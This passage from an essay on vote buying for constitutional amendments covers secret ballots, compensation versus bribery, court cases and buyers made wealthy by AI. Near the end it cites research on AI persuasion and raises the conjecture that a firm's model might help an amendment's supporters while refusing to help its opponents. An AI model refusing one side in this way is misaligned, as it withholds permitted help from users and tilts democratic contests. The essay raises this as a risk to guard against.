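Even if votes are secret, a buyer can promise to pay members if the amendment passes. Suppose a member would lose 9 if the amendment passed, and the buyer promises 10 if it does. The member now wants it to pass, so the buyer doesn't need to check how the member voted.

Whether secrecy raises the price depends on why members object. The table uses the earlier example of a 100-member house, in which 50 opponents have reserve prices of 1 to 50 and the buyer needs 17 of them to reach two-thirds. The last column is for a rule that requires a two-thirds majority in a secret vote and then again in an open one.

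| Why opponents object | Open vote | Secret vote | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The amendment would harm them | 18 pennies | 153 | 153 |
| Constituents would punish a yes vote | 153 | Almost nothing | 153 |
| Voting yes is against their conscience | 153 | At least 153 | At least 153 |

The 18-penny price depends on promises to pivotal members, which the buyer can't make without seeing the votes, so secrecy forces the buyer to compensate members in full. In the second row, secrecy helps the buyer, because members who held back only for fear of their constituents can vote yes unseen. Requiring both an open and a secret vote gives the higher of the two prices in every row.

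Dal Bó is more optimistic about the second row. He assumes that voters who can't tell which members approved a bad measure will replace every member. The buyer then has to compensate members for the expected loss of their seats, so a secret vote is never cheaper to buy than an open one. Voters might do this to a committee of three, but in a 100-member house they would also have to replace all the members who had opposed the measure.

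Dal Bó advises keeping votes secret unless constituents are well informed and can hold individual members to account. He adds that a government can exploit this accountability by promising projects to districts. Constituents who expect a hospital won't punish a member for voting yes, and an open vote lets the government see which districts to reward.

In *On the Buyability of Voting Bodies* (2007), the economists Felix Vardy and John Morgan treat secrecy as a rule that forces interest groups to pay for results instead of votes. They find it effective when groups compete, but much less so against a single dominant buyer, the case that most worries a drafter.

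### Paying opponents to stay away

A buyer can check whether someone stayed at home even when the ballot is secret. Morgan and Vardy (2012), in *Negative Vote Buying and the Secret Ballot*, find that the buyer's best strategy under a secret ballot is to pay lukewarm supporters to turn up and lukewarm opponents to stay at home. More people then act against their own preferences than under an open ballot, and the total cost may be lower. When New York introduced the secret ballot, newspapers there reported less vote buying and more payments to stay at home.

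In their model, paying for absences is never the best strategy when the ballot is open. This may not hold in a legislature, because missing a vote is usually safer for a member than voting yes on the record.

When a measure needs the votes of a fixed share of all members, staying out of the vote helps only its opponents, and everyone can see who does it. West Germany's government used this in April 1972, when the opposition tried to replace Chancellor Willy Brandt with Rainer Barzel in a secret ballot. Barzel needed 249 of 496 votes. The governing parties had most of their members stay in their seats, which proved that those members had not voted for him. Only 260 members voted, and Barzel got 247 votes, two short.

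At least two members of his own side had not voted for him. One of them, Julius Steiner, said in 1973 that he had taken 50,000 marks. Markus Wolf, who had run East Germany's foreign intelligence service, later confirmed that the service had paid him. The secret ballot didn't prevent the sale, and it made the sellers hard to identify. It also suited a buyer who cared only about the result and so didn't need to see individual votes.

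### Working out votes from the total

Even a perfectly secret ballot has a published total. Juels and colleagues give the example of a buyer who knows that all voters but one will vote Republican. If one Democratic vote turns up, the buyer knows who cast it. How well secrecy protects a voter depends on how uncertain the buyer is about the other votes.

Suppose a buyer pays 10 members of a house of 100 to vote yes in a secret ballot. If the buyer knows that 57 of the other 90 will vote yes, the buyer can work out from the total how many of the ten broke their promise. If the total is 64, three did, though the buyer can't tell which three. If the total is 57, all ten did, so the buyer knows how each of them voted.

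Now suppose that, of the other 90 members, 47 will certainly vote yes, 23 will certainly vote no, and 20 are undecided and equally likely to vote either way. Before the vote, the buyer thinks it equally likely that all ten will keep their promise or that a certain number will break it. The last column shows how likely it is, after the vote, that this number broke it.

| Total yes votes | Promises broken, if the buyer knows the other 90 votes | Chance of that many broken promises, if 20 members are undecided |
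|---|---|---|
| 66 | 1 | 52% |
| 64 | 3 | 70% |
| 62 | 5 | 92% |
| 57 | 10 | Almost 100% |

One member can cheat with little risk of discovery, but the buyer would notice if five did. The uncertainty also makes it expensive to pay members only if the amendment passes. If nine of the ten keep their promise, the tenth member's vote decides the outcome about 18 per cent of the time. A member who would need 10 to overcome a guilty conscience would therefore want about 57. The amendment would pass about 59 per cent of the time, so the buyer would pay an average of 33 for that vote, more than three times the price of an open vote.

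A lopsided result removes much of this protection. If the vote is 97 to 3, at least seven of the ten must have voted yes. If three other members have publicly opposed the amendment, the buyer can probably conclude that all ten voted yes.

Bribes can still work under a secret ballot if results are published for small groups. In *Buying votes with imperfect local knowledge and a secret ballot*, a broker keeps bribed voters loyal by making future bribes depend on whether the candidate's votes reach a threshold. The broker needs only the results for small groups, not a record of how each person voted. A legislature that votes in secret should therefore publish only the total for the whole house, with no breakdown by party or region.

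Publishing the total creates another danger if the buyer can also see individual votes. According to *Corruption, Competition, and Contracts*, an IMF working paper, payments that depend on both can cut the cost of buying votes, potentially to zero. The public needs the total to know whether the amendment reached two-thirds, so the individual votes should be secret.

### What voters lose

Italy and Brazil both reduced secret voting because members were using it to escape the consequences of their votes. For most of its history, Italy's Chamber of Deputies took the final vote on bills by secret ballot. Members of governing parties regularly voted against their own governments, and Italians called them *franchi tiratori*, or snipers. In October 1988 the Chamber made open voting the general rule. It kept secret votes for decisions about individuals and, on request, for subjects such as personal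 liberty and electoral law.

Presidential elections stayed secret, and in April 2013 Prodi received 395 votes when he needed 504. About a hundred electors on his own side did not vote for him. Most of them have never said so, and voters could not find out whether their representatives were among them.

Brazil provides a closer comparison, because the same house voted twice on the same member. Natan Donadon was already in prison for embezzlement when the lower house voted on his expulsion in August 2013. In a secret ballot, 233 deputies voted to expel him, 24 fewer than necessary. After a public outcry, Congress amended the constitution to require open votes on expulsions and presidential vetoes. In February 2014 the deputies expelled Donadon by 467 to 0. Public anger and his months in prison had probably changed some minds, but the difference is so large that many deputies must have been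 using secrecy to protect a colleague.

Deputies have since tried to bring some secret votes back. In September 2025 the lower house passed an amendment that would have required the Supreme Court to get Congress's permission, by secret ballot, before prosecuting a member. A Senate committee rejected it unanimously after large street protests.

Secrecy would also deprive investigators of evidence. In the *mensalão* case, Brazil's Supreme Court compared the number of proven vote sales with the size of the majority. After a secret vote, a court making that comparison couldn't tell whether the sellers had voted yes.

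### Does publicity mainly help party leaders?

Legislatures differ widely in how many of their votes they publish. *Who Benefits from More Transparency in Parliamentary Voting?* (2019), by the economists Christine Benesch, Monika Bütler and Katharina Hofer, cites a survey of 92 parliaments, in which 23 published no votes, 20 published all of them and 43 published a selection.

The three economists studied a change in how Switzerland's upper house votes. Until 2013 its members voted by a show of hands, and anyone who wanted to know how a member had voted had to search through online videos. In 2014 the house introduced electronic voting and began publishing members' votes. The economists watched the earlier videos and compared the upper house with the lower house, whose procedure had not changed, using 298 final votes and about 68,000 individual decisions.

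Benesch and colleagues found that members of the upper house were significantly less likely to vote against their party's line after the reform. They attribute this to pressure from parties, which could now monitor members more easily. In an earlier version of the study, they also found that members abstained more often when their party had a strong line, perhaps because abstaining was a safer way to dissent.

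The earlier votes were visible to anyone in the room, so the study measures the effect of making votes easier to check, not the effect of secrecy, and it has no data on bribery. But it suggests that published votes strengthen leaders, and a leader who can enforce discipline can sell more votes. With a secret ballot, a leader can promise a buyer 20 votes but can't punish members who vote the other way. Secrecy should therefore hinder sales by leaders more than sales by individual members.

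### Zimbabwe's demand for a secret ballot

Critics of Zimbabwe's amendment to lengthen presidential terms wanted members to vote in secret. Douglas Mwonzora, an opposition leader, told Parliament that legislators faced intimidation and harassment. The ruling party's chief whip, Pupurai Togarepi, replied that "Parliament is not a hiding place" and that Mwonzora had not asked for a secret vote on an earlier amendment, according to allAfrica's *Togarepi Exposes Mwonzora Over 'Shameless Hypocrisy' On Voting in Parly*.

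The justice minister, Ziyambi Ziyambi, had threatened rebels in the ruling party with recall, and an open vote would expose them. He said members would vote by walking to opposite sides of the house (allAfrica, *Members of Parliament Won't Have Secret Ballot On CAB3*). After the vote, Tendai Biti of the Constitution Defenders Forum criticised the lack of a secret ballot and said people had openly exchanged money and vehicles to influence the result (allAfrica, *Constitution Defenders Forum Calls for CAB3 to Be Scrapped*).

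The bill would have failed if 30 of its 216 supporters, about one in seven, had voted no. A secret ballot would have protected them from recall, so a rebellion of that size would at least have been possible. But it would not have removed the main inducement, which was that every member would get two more years in office if the bill passed, however they had voted. A secret ballot would even have let members vote for the bill while telling constituents they had opposed it.

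The open vote also showed that 35 opposition members supported the bill. Voters can use that information at the next election, though the bill postponed it to 2030.

### Which stages suit secrecy

The recommendations below favour secrecy when the danger of a powerful person intimidating members is greater than the danger of members betraying their voters.

| Stage | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
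| Committee votes | Open | The total is small, so a buyer could often work out the votes anyway |
| Votes on separate clauses | Open | They show which parts of a package members opposed |
| Final vote on an amendment that benefits people in office | Secret, then open, with the full threshold each time | Members can resist threats unseen, but must defend a yes vote in public |
| Final vote on any other amendment | Open | Members could otherwise defeat a popular reform unseen |
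| Election of a presiding officer | Secret | The winner will have power over those who voted against him or her |
| Expulsion of a member | Open | Members may protect a colleague, as in Brazil |
| Referendum | Secret | Voters represent only themselves |

Requiring two votes gives opponents of an amendment another chance to block it. They could pay members to reject it in the secret vote and, if it passed anyway, support it in the open one. This is why the table limits the double vote to amendments that benefit people in office. If senators could have voted secretly on the direct election of the Senate, they might have defeated it without having to answer for their votes.

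A drafter who adopts a secret vote should require two-thirds of all members, so that absences don't help someone buying an amendment's passage, and should publish who was absent and why. The standing orders of Switzerland's upper house already require something similar for open votes, a list of names showing which members abstained, did not take part or had given notice that they would be away all day. Members who are ill should be able to vote remotely, since someone trying to block the amendment could otherwise pay members to stay away and claim to be ill.

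Members also have to believe that the ballot is secret. Ascencio and Chang (2024) argue in *Does vote buying undermine confidence in ballot secrecy?* that politicians can weaken this belief by offering a bribe, since the offer suggests that they can check how people vote. Officials should therefore ban phones from the booth, let all parties inspect the equipment, and destroy the ballots once the period for a recount has passed.

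The law should punish a member for accepting a payment, regardless of how the member voted. A court that can annul a bought amendment should compare the number of members who took money with the margin of victory, because it can't know how they voted in a secret ballot.

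## Tell compensation from bribery

A law that punishes members for accepting payment shouldn't cover every payment connected with an amendment. Many good reforms hurt some people, and it is often right to compensate them. An assessor has to tell this compensation from bribes, even though both can win the same votes.

### Why compensation can be right

Suppose a legislature has 100 members, and each votes for whatever is best for their district. A reform would give 60 districts a gain of 10 each and cost the other 40 districts 9 each, for a total gain of 600 and a total cost of 360. Under simple majority rule, the members from the 60 winning districts could pass it and leave the other 40 with their losses. Under a two-thirds rule, they would need seven more votes, which they could get by paying seven of the losing districts 9 each.

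Now suppose another reform brings the same gains but costs each of the 40 districts 20, so it does more harm than good. The table shows what the winners would have to pay to pass each reform if districts accept payments exactly equal to their losses.

| Yes votes required, of 100 | Losing districts to compensate | Cost of passing the good reform | Cost of passing the harmful reform |
|---|---|---|---|
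| 51 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 67 | 7 | 63 | 140 |
| 75 | 15 | 135 | 300 |
| 91 | 31 | 279 | 620 |
| 100 | 40 | 360 | 800 |

The winners can pay at most their whole gain of 600. That is enough to pass the good reform under any rule, but not enough to pass the harmful one once the rule requires 91 votes. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell used this reasoning in 1896 to argue that parliaments should require near-unanimity to approve public spending. If a project is worth more than it costs, some way of sharing the taxes will leave nobody worse off.

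A two-thirds rule protects people much less. Under it, the harmful reform costs only 140 to pass, and even the good reform leaves 33 losing districts without compensation.

### Objections to the bargain

One objection to paying legislators is that their votes are not theirs to sell. In *Nevada Commission on Ethics v. Carrigan* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that legislators vote as trustees for their constituents and not by personal right. If a district bears the loss, the money should therefore go to the district. Robert Wechsler goes further in City Ethics' *Theories of a Legislator's Role That Lie Beneath Definitions of Corruption*, arguing that officials owe a duty to the whole community, so a member who wins money for the district at the expense of public trust is corrupt even if the constituents are delighted.

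A deal may also harm outsiders. The economist Randall Holcombe argues that a small elite can easily negotiate public policy among themselves, while most people can't take part. He says the resulting deals benefit the elite and often leave others worse off. In the example above, the outsiders are the 33 districts whose votes nobody needs. In real cases they can include future taxpayers and people without a vote.

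The sponsors may also break their promises. The "political Coase theorem", named after the economist Ronald Coase, holds that groups who can bargain freely will agree on the most valuable policy, whoever holds power, and share the gains. Daron Acemoglu's *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003) explains why this often fails. Courts can enforce a contract between two firms, but no outside body can make a government keep its promise to compensate people once it has what it wanted. The losers foresee this and resist reforms whose total gains would have exceeded the losses. In a laboratory experiment, *The Political Coase Theorem*, players reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, which supports Acemoglu's explanation.

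Even a constitutional guarantee can fail. After independence, the rulers of India's princely states gave up their power in return for annual payments, which the constitution guaranteed. The 1970 bill that fell one vote short in the Rajya Sabha would have ended these arrangements, and Parliament ended them with another amendment in 1971. A later two-thirds majority could also remove the DMK's guarantee on seats until 2051. Losers are safer if they receive the money when the reform takes effect.

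### Arguments about selling votes

The objections above concern bad bargains, but some writers object to any sale of votes. Hasen (2000), in *Vote Buying*, examines three reasons for banning the purchase of votes in elections. The first is equality, since the rich could buy more influence. The second is efficiency, since the purchases could waste resources. The third is inalienability, the idea that voters should not be able to transfer their votes. He argues that we should judge other practices, including logrolling, by whether these reasons apply to them, not by whether they look like vote buying.

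There are three objections to a dominant buyer of a constitutional amendment. The buyer has far more money than anyone else, may gain less than the public loses, and is paying members for a power they hold in trust. Logrolling, in which members trade votes with each other, raises less concern about equality because each member starts with one vote.

Levmore (2000), in *Voting with intensity*, asks whether a voting system can take account of strong feelings without giving more power to the rich. He imagines a candidate trailing 52 to 48 whose supporters promise to give $1 billion to environmental causes the leading candidate favours if their candidate wins. Levmore thinks such a promise might be criminal, but he sees weaknesses in the usual reasons for a ban. The law already lets money influence elections through campaign contributions, and poor voters might gain most from having something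 to sell. He still expects a market in votes to fail in large elections, because voters can't easily act together.

The theory of vote markets gives a stronger reason for caution. Casella and Turban (2014) ask whether a market in votes would serve a minority with strong feelings better than majority voting does. In their model, only the voter who cares most on each side buys votes, and each tries to buy a majority alone. As a result, a minority of any size wins about half the time in a very large electorate.

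In *Vote Markets*, the philosopher Christopher Freiman argues that voters should be legally allowed to sell their votes. Critics object that people should use their votes for the public good. He replies that this may be a moral duty but would make a poor legal one, because a state that enforced it would have to restrict much more than vote selling. *Vote markets, democracy and relational egalitarianism* (2022) argues that vote markets are wrong even where rich and poor have equal influence, because people who buy and sell votes don't treat one another as equals with views on a shared decision.

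Freiman's reply is weaker when applied to legislators. They hold office under public rules, and the law already gives them duties that voters don't have, such as declaring their financial interests.

### What counts as corruption

The law professor Deborah Hellman argues that defining legislative corruption requires first deciding what a legislator is supposed to do. In *Defining corruption and constitutionalizing democracy*, she distinguishes three views of corruption: as a distortion of the legislator's judgment, as unequal influence over the legislator, and as the sale of favours.

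Suppose a member who opposes an amendment votes for it because the government has promised their district a hospital. If legislators should vote on an amendment's merits, this is corrupt, since a hospital is no reason to change the constitution. If they should respond to their constituents, it may be acceptable. If corruption means selling favours, the answer depends on whether a benefit to the district counts as payment to the member.

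She wants courts to leave this choice mostly to legislatures. That is risky for constitutional amendments, because the members who set the standard may be selling their votes.

Hellman's later article, *A Theory of Bribery* (2017), proposes a simpler rule for bribery alone. A trade is bribery only if the member receives something from outside politics, so selling a vote for money is bribery but trading it for another vote is not. Campaign contributions are controversial because they can count as either money or politics. An article from the University of Virginia School of Law describes a ruling that fits her theory. An appeals court overturned five of Illinois governor Rod Blagojevich's convictions because trading one appointment for another was not bribery, but upheld those for trying to sell a Senate seat for money.

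The theory makes it easier to defend a package deal against a charge of bribery, but it doesn't make the deal fair to outsiders. The theory is also hard to apply to a member who votes yes and becomes an ambassador, because an ambassadorship is a political post that comes with a personal salary.

### A test in six steps

An assessor can put these questions to any payment or concession connected with an amendment:

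1. Who receives it? Compensation goes to the people who bear the loss. A payment to a member, a relative or a member's firm needs a special explanation.
2. What loss does it cover? The amendment itself should cause the loss, the payment should not greatly exceed it, and the recipient should have had a right to what he or she is losing.
3. Did the sponsors announce it before the vote?
4. Is it in the legal text, where anyone can read it and a court can enforce it?
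5. Does everyone with the same loss receive the same terms, or only those whose votes the sponsors needed?
6. Does it depend on how an individual votes?

A payment that depends on how an individual votes is a bribe, even if the answers to the other questions suggest compensation. A payment that depends on whether the amendment passes is less suspicious, because a failed amendment causes no loss to compensate. But if the payment is much larger than the loss, the recipient has a reason to want the amendment passed, so the assessor should examine the excess.

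Here are the answers for five cases.

| Payment | Recipients | Loss covered | Announced, and in the law? | Same terms for all? | Tied to individual votes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Equivalent, 1707 | Darien shareholders received more than half | A share of English debts, and the failed colony | Yes | Yes, but one party expected to control it | No |
| Irish borough payments, 1800 | Owners of seats | Seats that the union abolished | Yes | Yes | No |
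| Slavery compensation, 1833 | Slave owners | Ownership of people | Yes | Yes, by formula | No |
| German climate fund, 2025 | A public fund | None, because it was a policy concession | Yes | No, the Greens bargained for it | No |
| Vehicles in Zimbabwe, 2026 | Individual members | None | Announced, but not in the law | No | Unproven |

The Equivalent was partly compensation, since Scots would start paying towards England's existing debts. The money for Darien is harder to justify because the colony failed years before the union, though the treaty also dissolved the company behind it and English hostility had contributed to the failure. The promise to let a small party control the money was closer to a bribe than the money itself was.

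The Irish payment compensated borough owners for losing the power to choose members of parliament, but that power should have belonged to the voters. A generation later, in 1832, Britain's Reform Act abolished 56 boroughs, many with hardly any voters, without compensating their patrons. The Irish payment was therefore fair only by the standards of its time.

### Britain in 1833: paying the wrong people

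The Slavery Abolition Act of 1833 freed about 800,000 people, most of them in the Caribbean. Parliament granted £20 million to their owners, roughly two-fifths of the government's annual spending and an average of about £25 for each person freed. The planters' allies had pushed this up from an earlier offer of a £15 million loan. Dozens of members of Parliament received some of the money.

The freed people received no compensation. From August 1834 most of them had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices", without wages, for up to 45 hours a week. The Act allowed this to last until 1840 for field workers, though it ended in 1838. This unpaid labour was, in effect, part of the owners' compensation.

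The sponsors announced the payment, wrote it into law, applied a formula to all owners and ignored how anyone had voted. The payment also covered less than half of the official valuation of about £45 million. An assessor who checked only these points would approve it, missing that the owners had no right to what they lost and that the people with the strongest claim to compensation had no votes.

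The payment may still have been worth making if it ended slavery sooner, just as a family may be right to pay a ransom. It is uncertain whether Parliament could have abolished slavery in 1833 without it. In February 1865, President Lincoln drafted a comparable offer of $400 million to the slave states, with half dependent on ratification of the Thirteenth Amendment. He dropped it after his cabinet unanimously opposed it.

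A higher voting threshold would have strengthened the planters' position in 1833, because supermajority rules make sponsors pay whoever can block a measure, whether or not they deserve compensation.

### A public fund and private cars

The German concession resembles Levmore's imaginary offer because the money went to a cause the other side cared about. The terms are in the constitution, and no Green member gained personally. The Greens got more than other parties because their votes were necessary, which is ordinary bargaining. The burden on future taxpayers is a reason to criticise the policy, but it isn't a sign of bribery.

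The vehicles in Zimbabwe give the opposite result. They compensated nobody for a loss, and announcing a gift in public doesn't make it compensation.

The government also removed two proposals from the same bill, one to merge two human rights commissions and one to let traditional chiefs take part in party politics, according to The Zimbabwe Mail. These were legitimate concessions because they changed the bill to meet objections to it. The two extra years in office were also an inducement. They would pass most steps of the test, but they went to the legislators themselves, who had lost nothing.

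### India: taking the money is the crime

India's constitution protects members of Parliament from legal proceedings over anything they say or how they vote in the house. In 1993 P. V. Narasimha Rao's government survived a no-confidence vote by 265 to 251, and investigators alleged that several members had taken money to support it. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled that members who took bribes and then voted were immune from prosecution. One accused member had no immunity because he had not voted, so the ruling left members who kept a corrupt bargain safer than those who broke it.

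On 4 March 2024, in *Sita Soren v. Union of India*, seven judges of India's Supreme Court unanimously overruled the 1998 decision, according to Supreme Court Observer's *MLA Bribery*. Soren, a state legislator in Jharkhand, was accused of taking a bribe in a 2012 election for the upper house, although she then voted for her own party's candidate. Verdictum's *Bribery is not protected by parliamentary privilege* reports the judges' conclusion that the offence is complete when the bribe changes hands, whatever the member does next. Prosecutors therefore don't need to prove how a member voted, so the rule could also work with a secret ballot.

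The ruling decided whether a bribed member can face trial, not whether the bribed vote counts, so a conviction would not by itself undo an amendment. Members also keep their immunity for honest speeches and votes, though Verfassungsblog's *Privileges Constrained* (2024) explains that the court now reads this immunity narrowly.

The ruling also does not affect lawful inducements, such as extra seats for a state, or an employer's threat to leave. Enforcement is another weakness, because India's Central Bureau of Investigation, which handles many such cases, comes under the central government. A government that had bought votes would have little reason to pursue the sellers.

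### The United States: rewards after the vote

While James Snyder was mayor of Portage, Indiana, the city bought $1.1 million worth of rubbish trucks from one company, and the next year the company paid him $13,000. (He is not the economist whose model of vote buying appears earlier.) Prosecutors used section 666 of the federal criminal code against him. As quoted in Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Snyder v. United States* (2024), the section forbids most state and local officials to accept anything of value corruptly, "intending to be influenced or rewarded" in connection with business worth $5,000 or more.

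The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the law covers bribes but not gratuities, which are rewards for past acts (SCOTUSblog, *Snyder v. United States*). The dissenters relied on the word "rewarded", which the majority read as referring to payments agreed beforehand. Regulation Tomorrow's *SCOTUS continues to curtail prosecutors* (2024) quotes the definition of a bribe as a payment "made or agreed to before an official act", so a corrupt deal made before the act is still illegal if the payment comes later.

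The ruling leaves state laws on gifts in place. It also doesn't apply to members of Congress, because a separate federal law forbids them to accept rewards for official acts even without a prior agreement. So a senator who took a reward for voting to propose a constitutional amendment would commit a federal crime, whereas a state legislator who took the same reward for ratifying it might not. Even a clear bribe might be hard to prosecute under section 666, because a vote on an amendment has no obvious value in dollars.

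Rewards can influence votes without any agreement. If a member sees a rich donor regularly reward helpful colleagues and expects a 60 per cent chance of a $50,000 gift, that chance is worth about $30,000 to the member before the vote. Chivayo's gifts could work this way on members who had not yet received one.

Zimbabwe's law is stricter on paper, but a broad ban doesn't protect anyone if prosecutors don't enforce it. The Zimbabwean's *Chivayo CAB 3 ‘bribes’ backfire* (2026) reports that, besides the ban on rewards for supporting a bill, Zulu's court application cites a criminal offence of inducing officials and parliamentary rules under which members should have declared the gifts.

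A drafter could ban members from accepting any personal benefit from someone with an interest in an amendment, from the day a sponsor introduces it until perhaps five years after the final vote. The ban should cover jobs as well as gifts. It should exempt only compensation that the amendment itself grants on equal terms to everyone who suffers the same loss. Members who would receive such compensation should declare it before they vote.

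## Test the rule against a buyer enriched by AI

A decisive lead in artificial intelligence could make a firm, a state or a small group richer than any buyer in the earlier cases. An assessor can test a rule against such a buyer by checking which estimates the lead would change. Some of these changes are already visible, and others are conjecture.

### Has an AI firm sought a constitutional amendment?

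Nobody has shown that an AI firm has bought legislators' votes for a constitutional amendment or sponsored one. The nearest case is in California, where technology founders and investors paid for an amendment in November 2026.

A health workers' union proposed Proposition 40, a one-time tax of 5 per cent on the wealth of Californian billionaires. Its opponents campaigned against it and paid for a rival measure, Proposition 42. This was a constitutional amendment to ban new state taxes on business interests, intellectual property and financial assets, according to the official summary in the California Secretary of State's *Prohibits New State Personal Property Taxes and Certain Retroactive State Taxes*. Voters rejected the tax by 52.8 to 47.2 per cent, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (2026), and approved the ban by about 2.6 points,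 according to Hindustan Times' *California voters pass ban on wealth taxes*.

Wallace (2026), in *Sergey Brin’s $102 million helped sink California’s billionaire tax*, names Brin, a co-founder of Google, as the ban's main funder. Google is a leading AI developer, but Brin gave the money himself, the ban concerned tax, and it is hard to say how much of his fortune comes from AI.

The donors did not need any legislator's vote, because Californians can propose an amendment by petition and pass it by a simple majority. The legislature needs two-thirds of each house to put one to the voters. As Tsebelis's point about alternative routes would suggest, the buyers took the cheaper one. Their opponents can use the same route. A lawyer quoted by Hindustan Times notes that citizens could permit a wealth tax and impose one in a single amendment.

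A related case is OpenAI's backing, in January 2026, of a California ballot measure on children's use of chatbots. CalMatters (2026) reported that the measure would amend the state constitution, but the filed text, in the California Attorney General's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), would change only an ordinary law. Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative* also describes it that way. However, one clause would let the legislature alter the law only with the votes of two-thirds of the members of each house, and only to further the law's purposes. If voters had approved the measure by a bare majority, 14 of the 40 state senators could then have blocked any change by the legislature.

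Common Sense Media (2026), the children's charity that wrote the measure, called it the most comprehensive effort of its kind in the country. But EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined a coalition that asked OpenAI to withdraw it, arguing that its protections were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue.

New Hampshire legislators did consider an amendment creating a right to use computing power, AI's main resource. FastDemocracy's *relating to the right to compute* (2025) records that a committee voted 17 to 0 to recommend rejecting it, and that the state's lower house rejected it in January 2026. The record doesn't connect any AI firm with the proposal.

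### Money has stopped being the limit

The table compares sums from the earlier cases, converted roughly to today's prices, with political spending in the United States in 2026. The Brazilian and Nigerian figures show what a buyer would have spent by paying the reported price for every vote the rule required, though nobody did so.

| Spending | Approximate total |
|---|---|
| Bribes alleged in Montana, 1899 | $17 million |
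| 308 Brazilian deputies at the price on the 1997 tapes | $120 million |
| 313 Nigerian legislators at the price alleged in 2006 | $200 million |
| Two rival political networks funded largely by the AI industry, 2026 | $117 million |
| Committee against California's wealth tax, 2026 | $333 million |
| Elon Musk, whose companies include an AI developer, 2026 | $445 million |

The figures for Musk and the two networks come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The California total comes from KSL's *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires*.

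One donor could have paid any of these totals. Ynetnews' *The ‘Avengers’ won* puts Brin's fortune at about $260 billion, more than a thousand times the Nigerian figure. He would have owed about $13 billion under a 5 per cent tax if he had not moved to Nevada before the qualifying date. His $102 million was less than 1 per cent of that bill. Holding wealth in shares was no obstacle, since donors gave the committee more than two-thirds of its late contributions as stock.

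Lawful political spending differs from bribery, and a person who gives openly to a campaign may never consider bribing anyone. The comparison shows only that a lack of money would not stop such a buyer, who would still face opponents' money, members' reluctance and the risk of exposure.

### What the 2026 elections showed about rivals

The price of a supermajority depends mainly on W, the most the strongest opponent would spend. In 2026 people from the AI industry funded both sides of the debate about regulation. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal rules. Public First, which wants stricter ones, has received money from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.

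Public First and Leading the Future clashed most directly over Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law and was running for Congress. According to NDTV Profit, Public First spent $15 million to support him and Leading the Future contributed $8 million to efforts to defeat him. Bores lost the primary, so the side with almost twice the money can lose, at least when it has to persuade voters.

Of Leading the Future's 48 candidates, 41 won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, but the comparison means little because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated shortly before the election that only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign-finance observers attributed the small share to public anger about data centres and AI. Musk, by contrast, spent roughly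 $224 million on Republicans in Texas, where Democrats then won nearly every statewide race (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

Winning candidates can also disappoint their donors. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then backed state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. The group could not take the money back, whereas someone paying monthly retainers could have stopped paying.

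People who oppose each other on regulation may work together on tax. About 80 donors financed the committee against California's wealth tax, and some two dozen of them or their representatives spoke every Tuesday for months, pressing one another to give more. Opponents of the tax spent $378 million, while its supporters raised $33.5 million. If both sides had been paying legislators for a two-thirds majority, the formula for a buyer with a rival would put the price at about three times $33.5 million, or roughly $100 million, which is slightly less than Brin alone gave.

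An AI firm may gain more from using a supermajority rule to block changes than from buying a supermajority to pass them. After the election, a spokesman for Leading the Future said that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the US Senate. If so, a group that wants fewer rules needs to keep only 41 senators on its side to block new ones.

### Information, persuasion and bargaining

In the earlier estimates, votes cost much less when the buyer knew every member's reserve price. AI could plausibly work out those prices from members' speeches, voting records, debts and donors, but nobody has published a test of how accurately it does so for legislators.

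The evidence on persuasion is much better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about a neutral subject, and how much further AI moved it.

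| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while talking to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity raised it by less than 7 pence.

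AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

Three things limit how far this result applies to an amendment. The participants were survey volunteers with no constituents, party or career at stake. AI's lead was smaller among people who knew more about the issue. After five to ten months, the effect of AI persuasion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, though the effect of human persuasion was no longer detectable. An amendment that has to pass several votes over a year would need repeated persuasion.

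A buyer might do better to persuade constituents than members. If voters become less hostile to the amendment, members who oppose it for fear of them risk less by voting yes, so their reserve prices fall. But reaching voters is difficult. The conversations in the study lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the participants were paid to take part.

The firm that builds the system has a further advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that suppliers could decide which positions their models will argue for, and so tilt a contest even if both sides have equal access. If an amendment favoured the firm, its model might help supporters write their case but refuse to help opponents.

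AI might also make many-sided bargains easier to reach, by finding a package that satisfies enough members and revising it as they object, though this is conjecture. Even if it did, that would not solve the problem of broken promises that Acemoglu identified.

### Is the cheapest set of votes hard to compute?

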